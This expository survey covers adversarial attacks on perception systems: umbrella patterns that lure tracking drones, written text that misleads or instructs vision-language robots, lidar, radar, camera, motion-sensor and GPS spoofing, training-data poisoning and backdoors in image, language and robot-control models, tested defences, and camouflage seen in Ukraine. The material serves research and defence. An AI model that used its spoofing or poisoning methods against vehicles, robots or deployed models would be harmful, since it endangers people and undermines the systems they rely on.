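A tracking drone follows a person at a fixed distance, and most such drones judge the distance from the size of the box that the tracker draws around the person. If the box shrinks, the drone responds as if the person were moving away and flies closer until the box is back to its original size. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *FlyTrap* with a patterned umbrella. When the person opens it toward the drone, the tracker draws its box around only a small part of the pattern. If the box is half as wide as it should be, the drone comes to about half its usual distance from the person.

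The umbrella appears larger and more detailed in the drone's camera image as the drone approaches, so Xie and colleagues optimised some patterns over a series of decreasing distances to keep the box shrinking. They tested the idea on recorded video, on a drone they had built, and on commercial products, and the results of these tests need to be considered separately.

In tests on video, an attack counted as successful when the tracker's box was small enough, lay inside the umbrella and had a high enough confidence score. The success rate, averaged over a range of thresholds and four public trackers, was 53.6%. An umbrella printed with a picture of the tracked person had a success rate of 36.0%. With a new person in a new place, the two rates fell to 34.0% and 12.6%, respectively.

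**On their own drone**, whose trackers they knew, the progressive patterns brought it within half a metre in every trial, close enough to hit with the umbrella. Patterns without the progressive design never brought it that close. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward until the box was back to its original size, so the trials tested the camera and the tracker but not the flight. Every pattern, progressive or not, brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every trial, but some trials started closer than that.

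The researchers flew three commercial drone models ten times each without knowing their software. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never crashed. The two lighter drones, which normally follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. In one demonstration, the researchers drew the DJI Mini in and caught it with a net.

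Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. Its pattern, made with the simpler method rather than the progressive design, looked somewhat like a standing person. Patterns of this kind also transferred better between the public trackers, at 13.1% compared with 4.0% for the progressive ones. The attack that worked against unknown software was therefore close to an ordinary decoy that gave the tracker a small false person to follow. The specialised patterns worked best where the attacker knew the model.

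Xie and colleagues also tested three defences that look for inconsistencies over time or between models. The first checks whether the box moves and changes shape as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the basic attack but only 2.8% against an adaptive attack designed to keep the box plausible. The second also compares the tracker with a separate object detector and checks the person's pose. It caught 52.4% of adaptive attacks, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time. The third predicts the drone's motion, and in simulation the attack evaded it at every alarm setting the researchers tried. These tests used recorded or simulated tracking, not the commercial drones.

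People may not notice the attack either. In an online survey of 200 people, 5.9% called the pattern suspicious, though they saw pictures of umbrellas, not someone pointing one at a drone.

### When the interpreter can read

Systems built on vision-language models can read words in the scene, which gives them a weakness that a simple sign classifier lacks. An attacker can fool them by writing something false on an object, without gradients, a substitute model or a special pattern. Large plain letters are also legible from different distances and angles, so they stay recognizable in camera images much better than a fine texture does.

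In the original demonstration, in 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on an apple, and a CLIP encoder classified the apple as an iPod. The encoder represents what an image shows and what is written in it in the same list of numbers, and training to match images with captions rewards it for using both. When the two conflict, the writing can determine the classification, even though a person can read the label and still recognize the apple.

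Unlike a false label, a written instruction can make a robot do the wrong thing even when it has identified every object correctly. A vision-language model that controls a robot receives its orders as text, and it can also read text in the camera image. If nothing reliably distinguishes the operator's words from words on a wall, the model may treat a sentence on the wall as an order. Li and colleagues describe how weaknesses accumulate in this way as machines gain abilities. A robot that understands language can be attacked through language, and one that also plans and acts can make physical movements based on a misunderstanding.

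Hardening a model against small perturbations does not solve this problem, because the letters are large and the model reads them correctly. Blurring or masking all writing before the image reaches the model would stop a false label from affecting an object classifier, but it would be a poor solution for a car, which has to obey some of the writing it sees. The car needs a way to judge which signs to obey, and a forged sign may look exactly like a real one.

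## How can a sensor be made to report what is not there?

Sensor spoofing corrupts a measurement by sending the sensor a false signal. The sensor accepts the signal because, as *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains, it arrives through the same channel as a genuine one. If false laser pulses put a wall of points in front of a car, even a perfect classifier should report a wall. Stickers on a stop sign cause a different kind of error, because the camera records them accurately and a model then misclassifies the image. Hardening the classifier cannot remove errors caused by spoofing, so the defence has to start with the sensor or with a comparison between sensors.

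Some attacks fall between the two cases. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on systems that recognise drones by their radio transmissions. The receiver turns the radio signal into a picture of its strength at each frequency and moment, and an object detector searches the picture. The attacker transmits an extra waveform with a tenth of the power of the drone's own signal, and the receiver records the sum of the two. In an office, at distances of 3 to 7 metres, five detectors missed between 71.5% and 100% of the target drone's signals, compared with at most 9.6% without the extra waveform. They still found most signals from other drones. In digital tests, random noise had almost no effect. Because the waveform is an adversarial example sent by radio, Gazit and colleagues suggest adversarial training as one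 defence, though it would not help against the false wall.

### False points in a lidar scan

A lidar fires short laser pulses and times their reflections. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between firing and return. Light from an object 10 metres away returns after about 67 nanoseconds. Each return gives one point, and a full sweep gives a three-dimensional "point cloud". A basic lidar has no means of telling its own light from anyone else's. If an attacker's pulse arrives 33 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, and is stronger than the true echo, the lidar records a point 5 metres away.

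In 2015 Petit and others were the first to make a lidar report a false object, by picking up its pulses and sending them back. A relayed pulse can only arrive late, so the false object always appeared farther away than the attacker's device, and in the same direction. In 2017 Shin and others made false objects appear closer than the device. Their target lidar fired in a fixed sequence, so they could predict the next pulse and make a false return arrive before the true one. They created only about ten points. By 2020 other groups had reached about 200, compared with the roughly 2,000 that a real car just ahead would produce.

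Researchers made spoofing more effective by exploiting the detection model as well as the sensor. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reproduced Shin's attack and found that blind spoofing had limited effect on a learned detector. It then computed patterns of false points tailored to the model. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports a claimed success rate of 75%.

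Better equipment has since made that step unnecessary, at least against an old lidar. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) created more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees of the Velodyne VLP-16's view, and could draw a car, a person or a line of text. Points missed their intended positions by about 10 centimetres within a sweep, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres from one sweep to the next.

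Nearly all the earlier studies had used the VLP-16 too, and it turned out to be a poor guide to other lidars. Sato and colleagues tried to inject points into seven models, and the VLP-16 was the only one on which they could draw a chosen shape. Three features got in the way on the others:

- **Simultaneous firing.** Some lidars fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers, so the false points appear in groups at equal distances.
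- **Timing randomisation.** Many newer lidars vary the moment of firing, which makes the next pulse unpredictable. On the five models that Sato and colleagues measured, this would scatter false points by a typical 1.5 to 110 metres.
- **Pulse fingerprinting.** A few lidars send a pair of pulses for each measurement and accept only returns with the right interval between them. Rapid random pulses sometimes matched the interval by chance, but they produced only 113 false points.

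Manufacturers added the last two features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, not to stop attackers. How well they protect against a false car depends heavily on the detection software. Sato and colleagues applied the measured timing errors to simulated point clouds and tested versions of one popular detector, each trained on different data. Without randomisation, the attack succeeded against every version at least 88% of the time. With randomisation, the average success rate fell to 10% for a version from Baidu's Apollo driving project and 16% for one trained on Waymo data, but stayed at 90% for one trained on Lyft data and 100% for one trained on nuScenes data.

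The Lyft and nuScenes versions could recognise a car from as few as ten of its points. This sensitivity helps a self-driving car detect a mostly hidden vehicle, but it also lets a crude scatter of false points pass as a vehicle. These versions were also the hardest to trick into missing a real car, because an attacker had to erase almost all of its points. Adjusting a detector to resist one attack may therefore make the opposite attack easier.

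### Making a pedestrian disappear

Removing an object takes less precision than faking one. The attacker floods the lidar with rapid pulses and doesn't need to know when the lidar fires. The lidar detects one of these strong pulses instead of the weaker true echo and records a random distance. Points that belonged to a car scatter along the beams, and the detector no longer finds the car. In an outdoor test by Sato and colleagues, five real vehicles disappeared from the output of Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

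Timing randomisation is a weak defence here because the flood covers every possible moment. In simulated driving at 40 km/h, a car with a timing-randomised lidar hit the hidden vehicle in all ten trials when the attack began 17 to 20 metres away. A car with a fingerprinting lidar never hit it.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) overcame pulse fingerprinting with a more intense flood of attack pulses, which raised the chance that two of them would be separated by the interval the lidar accepts. The attack removed 96% of the points from one fingerprinting lidar and all of them from another, across an area large enough to cover a pedestrian or a car. The earlier flood had removed at most about 20%.

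They also tested the attack outside the laboratory, using a roadside device to track an approaching car from 110 metres away and try to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The table shows the results at 60 km/h for a lidar with random timing and for one with fingerprinting, along with how often the detector found the pedestrian without interference.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Random timing: attack success | Random timing: found without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: found without attack |
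|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

A car at this speed needs about 20 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. Against random timing, the attack hid a pedestrian the detector would otherwise have found, almost until the car was too close to stop. The evidence that the attack works against fingerprinting is good only beyond 50 metres, where the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack, so a 50% success rate there is little evidence that the attack had an effect.

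In these runs the car carried a lidar, but no software used the lidar's data to drive it. To test a vehicle that did drive on lidar data, the researchers used a small autonomous vehicle with an older lidar, at much lower speeds. At up to 5 km/h, it hit an inflatable car that it had previously stopped 7 metres short of. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

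False points can also mislead a robot about its own position if it locates itself by matching each scan to a map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack of this kind that does not depend on the shape of the surroundings. The attacker has to know the lidar's scan pattern, so randomising the lidar's timing may defeat the attack. A software defence in the same paper suppressed sudden errors in position.

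### Rejecting foreign light

Making a fingerprint more complicated would improve it but conflicts with eye safety. Safety rules limit the laser's total power, so a lidar that sends N pulses for each measurement has to divide the power among them. According to the 2023 study by Sato and colleagues, this reduces its range to about 1/√N of the single-pulse range, so sending four pulses instead of one would halve it.

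Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, get more out of two pulses by varying their strengths as well as the interval between them. For each shot k, the lidar chooses an interval Δtₖ and a ratio of strengths rₖ at random. It accepts a returning pair, with measured interval Δt and ratio r, only if

|Δt − Δtₖ| ≤ τ and |r − rₖ| ≤ ε,

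where τ and ε are small tolerances. Distance and a dark surface weaken an echo, but they weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives. An attacker's flood may contain two pulses at the right interval, but they will seldom have the right ratio too.

With a pedestrian at 40 metres, the method preserved 73% of measurements under attack, whereas none survived without it. The test only partly reproduced the design. The team scanned an indoor scene twice, at two laser strengths, and applied the strength check to the recordings afterwards. The chip has yet to make the check in real time on a single pair of pulses. The test also used the earlier flood attack rather than the stronger one that defeated timing fingerprints. Stopping a relay that sends back the lidar's own pulses would require a separate defence, because the copied pulses could carry the right fingerprint.

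The true echo survives a flood of attack pulses in the full record of light intensity over time, which a lidar normally discards after picking out the strongest peak. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, recovered it in lidars that fire several lasers at once. The attacker's wide beam reaches all the active receivers and leaves the same pattern in each, whereas the true echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot. Subtracting the average of the signals recovered at most 46% of points in simulated attacks. A neural network that learned to mark the attack pulses recovered at least 82% when the lidar fired four or more lasers at once.

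In tests of a real attack on a modified production lidar, the network restored 92% of the hidden vehicles in static scenes and 73% while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. It had trained only on simulated attacks, so it had not just memorised the test conditions. The 73% has no baseline because the team could not record the driving scenes without an attack. The method also needs raw data that most lidars do not supply.

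A lidar that cannot recover the scene might still detect the interference. Sato and colleagues argue that a flood leaves a distinctive random pattern that software should easily recognize, and that the car could then slow down. This would make a collision less likely, but an attacker who only wants to delay the car would succeed.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used electromagnetic interference, rather than light, to alter a lidar's output. The interference affected the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam, even though manufacturers test lidars for electromagnetic compatibility. Checking incoming pulses would probably not help if the fault is in the steering, because the lidar could measure a genuine echo correctly but assign it to the wrong direction.

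### Radar

Most car radars transmit chirps, short radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal has moved on to a higher frequency. The gap between the two frequencies gives the distance:

f = S · 2d/c,

where S is the rate at which the frequency rises. Suppose it rises by 30 MHz every microsecond. An echo from 50 metres away takes a third of a microsecond, so the gap is 10 MHz. If a false signal arrives a tenth of a microsecond later than that echo, or at a frequency 3 MHz lower, the gap is 13 MHz and the radar reports an object at 65 metres.

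The radar measures speed by comparing the phase of the echoes from successive chirps. An object approaching at 10 metres per second moves half a millimetre between chirps 50 microseconds apart. This shortens the round trip by 1 millimetre, about a quarter of a wavelength at 77 GHz, so the phase of the echo shifts by about a quarter of a cycle. A steady phase shift from chirp to chirp is equivalent to a small change in frequency, and an attacker can give a phantom object a speed by adding such a change to the false signal. *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2023) concludes that an attacker who controls the signal's arrival time and frequency can give a phantom any distance and speed.

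A radar system can reject a phantom object if its distance and speed disagree, for example if it comes closer while its measured speed stays at zero. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used a single rogue radar to change distance and speed together, so the phantom moved as a real vehicle would and would have passed such a check. Their victim radar detected a phantom car ahead making an emergency stop, or one speeding away.

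Early demonstrations often took place in conditions unlike those on a road. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) describes one where two radios exchanged signals through a 15-metre cable, and reports its own attack through the air in the band that cars use. Later attacks also need less prior knowledge of the radar. *Who is in Control?* (2020) assumed an attacker who knew the radar's type and the details of its chirps. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes a later system, MadRadar, that estimates those details from the radar's transmissions as they arrive. MadRadar can make the radar report a false object, miss a real one or show it in the wrong place. Another system, mmSpoof, which alters the radar's own signal and reflects it back, worked against commercial car radars from more than 100 metres away.

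The main countermeasure, similar to the one for lidar, is to vary the radar's chirps at random or hop between frequencies, so an attacker who prepares a copy in advance will transmit the wrong signal. The radar can also send its beams in an unpredictable order and reject any return that does not match a beam it has just sent.

The evidence for frequency hopping comes largely from work on accidental interference. Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, simulated traffic in which every vehicle had a radar that changed frequency at random, either for each chirp or each group of chirps. They found a high risk of malfunction in dense traffic. The simulation did not include an attacker trying to follow the hops. A device such as mmSpoof would not have to predict them, because the signal it reflects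 is already at the right frequency. An unpredictable chirp rate could still make its phantom harder to place.

### Cameras

An attacker can deceive a camera by adding light. A projector can put a false image on a sign or a road, much as paint would, but the image disappears when the projector is switched off. The camera records this image accurately. By contrast, light aimed into the lens can reflect between the glass elements and produce shapes that exist nowhere in the scene. A laser can overwhelm part of the picture, and because many cameras read an image row by row, a flickering laser may colour only some rows. If the camera responds to infrared, the attacker can use infrared light, which people nearby may not see.

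*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicles' perception systems, including laser attacks on sign recognition, object detection and camera systems that track the vehicle's position. Most of the studies relied on simulation or recorded data, and only some tested their attacks physically.

An infrared filter blocks infrared light but not a visible beam. A sensor that exposes every row at once prevents coloured bands, though a strong laser can still dazzle it. Evidence for defences is scarce across all the sensors in the review. About three-quarters of the studies either offered no defence or proposed one that addressed only a particular attack.

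Sound can also falsify a picture. Many cameras contain a motion sensor and move the lens or the image to compensate for shaking. In Poltergeist, an attack that Ji and others published in 2021, sound waves vibrate the motion sensor so that it reports movement while the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that did not happen and blurs the picture, even though the scene and the light entering the lens have not changed. An object detector may miss an object in the blurred image, detect one that is not there or mislabel one.

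This attack combines spoofing with an adversarial example, because the attacker has to find a blur that the model misreads. Training the detector on blurred images might reduce the errors but would not correct the false motion reading. Shielding the motion sensor from sound, or filtering its signal before the stabiliser uses it, deals with the cause.

### Motion sensors and satellite navigation

Drones and cars use the same kind of motion sensor to estimate how they are turning and accelerating. The sensor measures the movement of a tiny mass on springs. Sound at the mass's natural frequency can shake it and produce a false reading, and a machine that relies on that reading will move to correct for motion that did not happen. *Injected and Delivered*, a 2018 paper on this type of attack, describes it as a way to gain "implicit control" over a machine's actuators. Padding and filters help,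 and so does a second sensor that resonates at a different frequency, because one tone is unlikely to disturb both equally.

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. An error of one microsecond in an arrival time changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 300 metres. The signals are very weak at ground level, and the format of ordinary civilian signals is public. An attacker can transmit stronger imitations with altered timing, then shift the calculated position gradually so that the receiver never detects a sudden jump. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) calls GPS spoofing more mature than other kinds of sensor spoofing.

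Encrypted or digitally signed signals are much harder to forge, but an attacker can still record genuine ones and rebroadcast them late, much as Petit did with laser pulses. Other defences look for signs of a false source. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites detectors that use the mobile phone network or Iridium communications satellites, and a 2016 method that uses several receivers. Genuine signals come from different parts of the sky, so receivers a few metres apart should compute positions a few metres apart. A single false transmitter sends every receiver the same combination of signals, so they compute nearly the same position. Yoshida and colleagues use a similar clue to detect attack pulses in a lidar, because one outside source leaves the same pattern in every receiver.

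## Can the adversary deceive the system while it is still learning?

A model trained on poisoned data already contains the attacker's errors when training ends. An attacker who instead uses a forged sign or a false laser pulse to deceive a finished system has to supply it again for each deception.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cars from trucks by length alone. Its training set contains three cars, 3, 4 and 5 metres long, and three trucks, 8, 9 and 10 metres long. A simple learning rule puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, 4 and 9, at 6.5 metres. The attacker adds two 12-metre trucks labelled "car" to the training set. The average "car" is now 7.2 metres long and the boundary moves to 8.1 metres. The classifier therefore calls the 8-metre truck a car, even though nobody has tampered with that truck or the sensor that measured it.

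The choice of points matters, because two mislabelled 8-metre trucks would have moved the boundary only to 7.3, leaving all three genuine trucks on the right side. In *SoK*, Papernot and colleagues note that poisoning usually requires some knowledge of how the model learns, because the attacker must find the changes that do the most damage. They distinguish between adding new examples, altering existing ones, and tampering with the learning algorithm itself. The last gives the attacker control of the model.

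### Lower accuracy, one wrong answer, or a hidden trigger

An attacker who wants to make a classifier generally unreliable must poison a lot of its training data. Papernot and colleagues cite a theorem by Kearns and others that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε if the adversary controls more than ε/(1 + ε) of the training data. For 90% accuracy, that limit is about 9%. The theorem assumes the worst possible adversary, and cruder attacks need more. Biggio and others had to flip about 40% of the labels at random to degrade a two-class support vector machine, or 30% when they started with the examples it classified most confidently. Any ordinary accuracy test would also reveal damage on this scale.

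Other attackers want the system to mislabel a single chosen input. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe "clean-label" versions of this attack, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label. One method slightly alters pictures of one class until the network represents them almost as it represents the target, a picture from another class. A network trained on the altered pictures tends to put the target in their class too. The attacker doesn't have to alter the target, and accuracy on other inputs barely changes.

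A backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger. In the truck example, the attacker could add long vehicles with an orange dot on the door, all labelled "car". A model that can detect the dot and is flexible enough will learn the correct rule about length, plus an exception for dots. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) points out that such a model has low error on both its corrupted training set and clean test data, so neither figure reveals the backdoor. The attacker can later get any truck classified as a car by painting a dot on its door, without computing a perturbation for that truck.

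### Learning from data the enemy supplies

To poison a model before it is deployed, an attacker needs access to the training set. If the system keeps learning in the field, the enemy may be able to poison it without that access, because the system collects its examples where the enemy operates. Its operators may have to let it keep learning, since retraining is the obvious response to new camouflage.

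Papernot and colleagues conclude that online learning, in which a model updates itself as new data arrive, often makes poisoning easier. Their example is an attack by Kloft and others on a detector that flags anything too far from the average of recent data. If the detector accepts any reading within 2 units of the average of the last ten, and all ten are 0, the attacker can submit a 2 without raising an alarm. The average then rises to 0.2, so the next reading can be 2.2 and the one after that 2.42. Each reading passes and moves the average closer to the readings the attacker wants to hide.

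Kott and Stump expect battlefield systems to learn from a very small number of samples, few of them labelled. Both conditions help the enemy. If the truck classifier had started with 300 cars averaging 4 metres, the two planted trucks would have moved its boundary by less than 3 centimetres instead of 1.6 metres. In deep learning, each sample normally changes the model only slightly. Kott and Stump suggest methods that give each sample more weight, or that adapt to a new environment in as little as one step. These would speed up learning, but would presumably also give planted samples more weight.

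Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) say in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, a NATO workshop report, that operational data are "almost always unlabeled and incomplete". Without labels, a system may have to label new data with its current model. If it misreads a disguised truck as a car, the truck enters the training set as a car, and the enemy has in effect supplied both the image and its label. The report also says that a device with little storage may delete training data before it returns from a mission. That would also destroy the evidence an investigator needs to find the poisoned data.

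The enemy does not need access to the stored data either. Perdisci and others defeated Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic, by putting misleading patterns into the traffic it would collect. An army could similarly mislead a system that learns from camera images by driving vehicles with a distinctive marking among civilian traffic for weeks, until the system associates the marking with civilians.

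### How much poison a backdoor needs

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested everyday objects as triggers for backdoors in face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without items such as sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They labelled some of the photographs containing one object as a different person and trained networks on the mixture. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the seven objects made one network, VGG16, name the attacker's chosen person 98% to 100% of the time. Its accuracy on clean photographs stayed at 98% or higher. In two other networks, some triggers reduced this accuracy to about 90%, a loss that a careful tester might notice.

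Earrings worked as a trigger only 69% of the time because the network focused on the face. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose to 99%. The attacker doesn't need photographs of people wearing the trigger, since a network trained on digitally added sunglasses also responded to real ones.

Printed patterns are less dependable as triggers. *Detector Collapse* (2024) found that they lost much of their effect as the camera's distance and angle changed, and that training the model to respond to the general features of a basketball worked better. Evidence from moving vehicles is more limited. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) reports success in 180 tests, but these used a small robot in an indoor laboratory.

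Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, used a trigger that is hard to see in aerial and satellite pictures. They poisoned 30% of the training images by blending in the coarse light and dark areas of another image, leaving the fine detail unchanged, and labelling each poisoned image as the next class on the list. The table compares this attack with an earlier one that used a white square, for one network, ResNet18, on two land-use collections. An attack counted as successful if the network misclassified the picture.

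| Collection and trigger | Clean accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced, blended image | 95.7% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| UC Merced, white square | 95.7% | 83.7% | 45.1% |
| AID, blended image | 94.7% | 93.6% | 97.6% |
| AID, white square | 94.7% | 93.1% | 93.6% |

The blended trigger covers the whole picture, so the attacker has to alter the image file. The white square is cruder but more practical, because someone could lay a white sheet on the ground, though Dräger and colleagues added the square by computer. The sheet would need to be 7.5 metres across, since the square is 25 pixels wide and each pixel in the UC Merced pictures covers 30 centimetres.

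An attacker would not have needed many images to reach shares of 25% or 30%, because these training sets were small. Wenger's 25% was about 140 photographs, and 30% of the UC Merced training set was 315 pictures. Experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger from 250 poisoned documents, but not from 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

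Adding clean data diluted the poison in the truck example but not here. The difference is probably that every example affects an average, whereas clean text never contains the trigger and so does little to make the model unlearn the exception. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model. They tested simple behaviours in text models, so the figure of 250 may not apply to a system that interprets images.

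An attacker who also controls the training process can poison even less of the data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. An object in the scene was meant to trigger the robot to carry out a different task from the one in its instructions. The attackers poisoned 1% of the demonstrations and ran the fine-tuning themselves, using separate sets of adjustable weights for the clean and the poisoned data. The attack succeeded in 78.2% of simulated trials on average, and it also worked on a real robot. The best earlier method, which mixed clean and poisoned data in the usual way, averaged 15.5% in simulation. An attacker who can only slip in data should probably expect a success rate closer to that.

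### Checking where the data came from

Large public image collections are often lists of web addresses, and whoever owns an address decides which picture it returns. Han and colleagues cite a finding by Carlini and others that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of one such collection, LAION-400M, by buying expired domains on its list. That is about 40,000 pictures. A defender can catch later substitutions by storing a digital fingerprint of each picture when compiling the list, but a picture that was already poisoned will still pass the check.

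Finished models need the same scrutiny as training data. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker trains a traffic-sign model with a backdoor and uploads it to a public platform. A buyer who checks only their own data will not find the backdoor. The trigger is fluorescent ink on the sign, which stays invisible until the attacker shines ultraviolet light on it.

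A digital signature can prove that a picture taken in the field came from a particular camera and that nobody has edited it since, but it cannot show whether the enemy staged the scene.

### Limiting the influence of odd examples

Robust training is meant to limit the effect of any poison that gets through. The truck classifier could use medians instead of averages. With two planted trucks, the median "car" is 5 metres long and the boundary is at 7, so the classifier labels all the genuine trucks correctly. A third planted truck raises the median to 8.5 metres and the boundary to 8.75, which is worse than the original error. The protection works only while genuine examples outnumber planted ones, and a system with few samples can lose that majority quickly.

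Papernot and colleagues describe more elaborate versions, including a penalty that makes support vector machines less sensitive to false labels. Most of these defences depend on the poisoned data looking unusual. Another proposal is to set aside trusted examples and watch for falling accuracy on them. This can expose general damage, but it can expose a backdoor only if the trigger happens to be in the trusted set.

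Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training for at least 1,700 steps after the last poisoned example, and a trigger that made a model switch from English to German slowly became less reliable. How quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

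### Filtering the data and searching for triggers

A filter is meant to remove poisoned examples before training. The 12-metre "cars" would be easy to find, but clean-label poison is much harder. In one study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of it. Many automatic filters compare new data with a reference set that the defender believes is clean. One of these filters performed worse than random selection when just one of its 100 reference images was poisoned.

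Han and colleagues instead compare each image with a small set of examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, their filter found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger. It discarded less than 2% of the training data and cut the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. However, the defender must already have discovered some of the poison, which is unlikely when the enemy tries something new.

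Other defences look for the backdoor itself. Neural Cleanse searches a trained model for a small change that would push any input into the same class. While the system is running, STRIP blends each incoming picture with random clean ones and raises an alarm if the label hardly varies, since a strong trigger would keep forcing the same answer. Wenger and colleagues tried both on their physical triggers, along with Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, two filters that look for unusual activity inside the network.

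| Trigger | Neural Cleanse: backdoored models detected | Spectral Signatures: poisoned photos found | Activation Clustering: poisoned photos found | STRIP: triggered inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
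| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Researchers had developed all four defenses against digital patterns. Real objects resemble things the network already represents, so photographs with and without them activate many of the same neurons. Activation Clustering also wrongly flagged more than half of the clean photographs. Removing the photographs that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining the model lowered the attack's success by less than 2%, because enough poisoned photographs remained for the attack to work.

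A search designed for physical objects does better. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, looked for natural triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method's top five candidates included the right trigger 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. Such a test covers only the version of the model examined, so a system that learns in the field would need a new test after every update, possibly on a device with little spare computing power.

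## Do real adversaries use these methods?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, usually on equipment they had built, bought or rented. There is much less evidence of attacks by real adversaries. The two best-known cases come from the war in Ukraine, where photographs clearly show that Russian forces put tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks. Their reasons can only be inferred, and no report on either case includes measurements of whether it worked.

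### Tyres on bombers

A satellite image from August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and along the top of its fuselage. Other types of aircraft later appeared with the same covering. Some observers thought the tyres might give a little physical protection against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) favours the explanation that they might prevent missiles from recognising the aircraft. Ukraine had recently acquired cruise missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with a stored library. Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, most likely to draw missiles away from the real ones.

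In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, a panel held by the think tank CSIS, that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this a "classic unclassified example", but named no country and gave no figures. Her remark is informed testimony that tyres can confuse image models. The War Zone took it as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but it is not evidence of what Russian commanders intended or that any missile went astray. A seeker that matches a scene against a stored picture also need not be a learned classifier, so fooling one might not involve the weaknesses that gradient attacks exploit.

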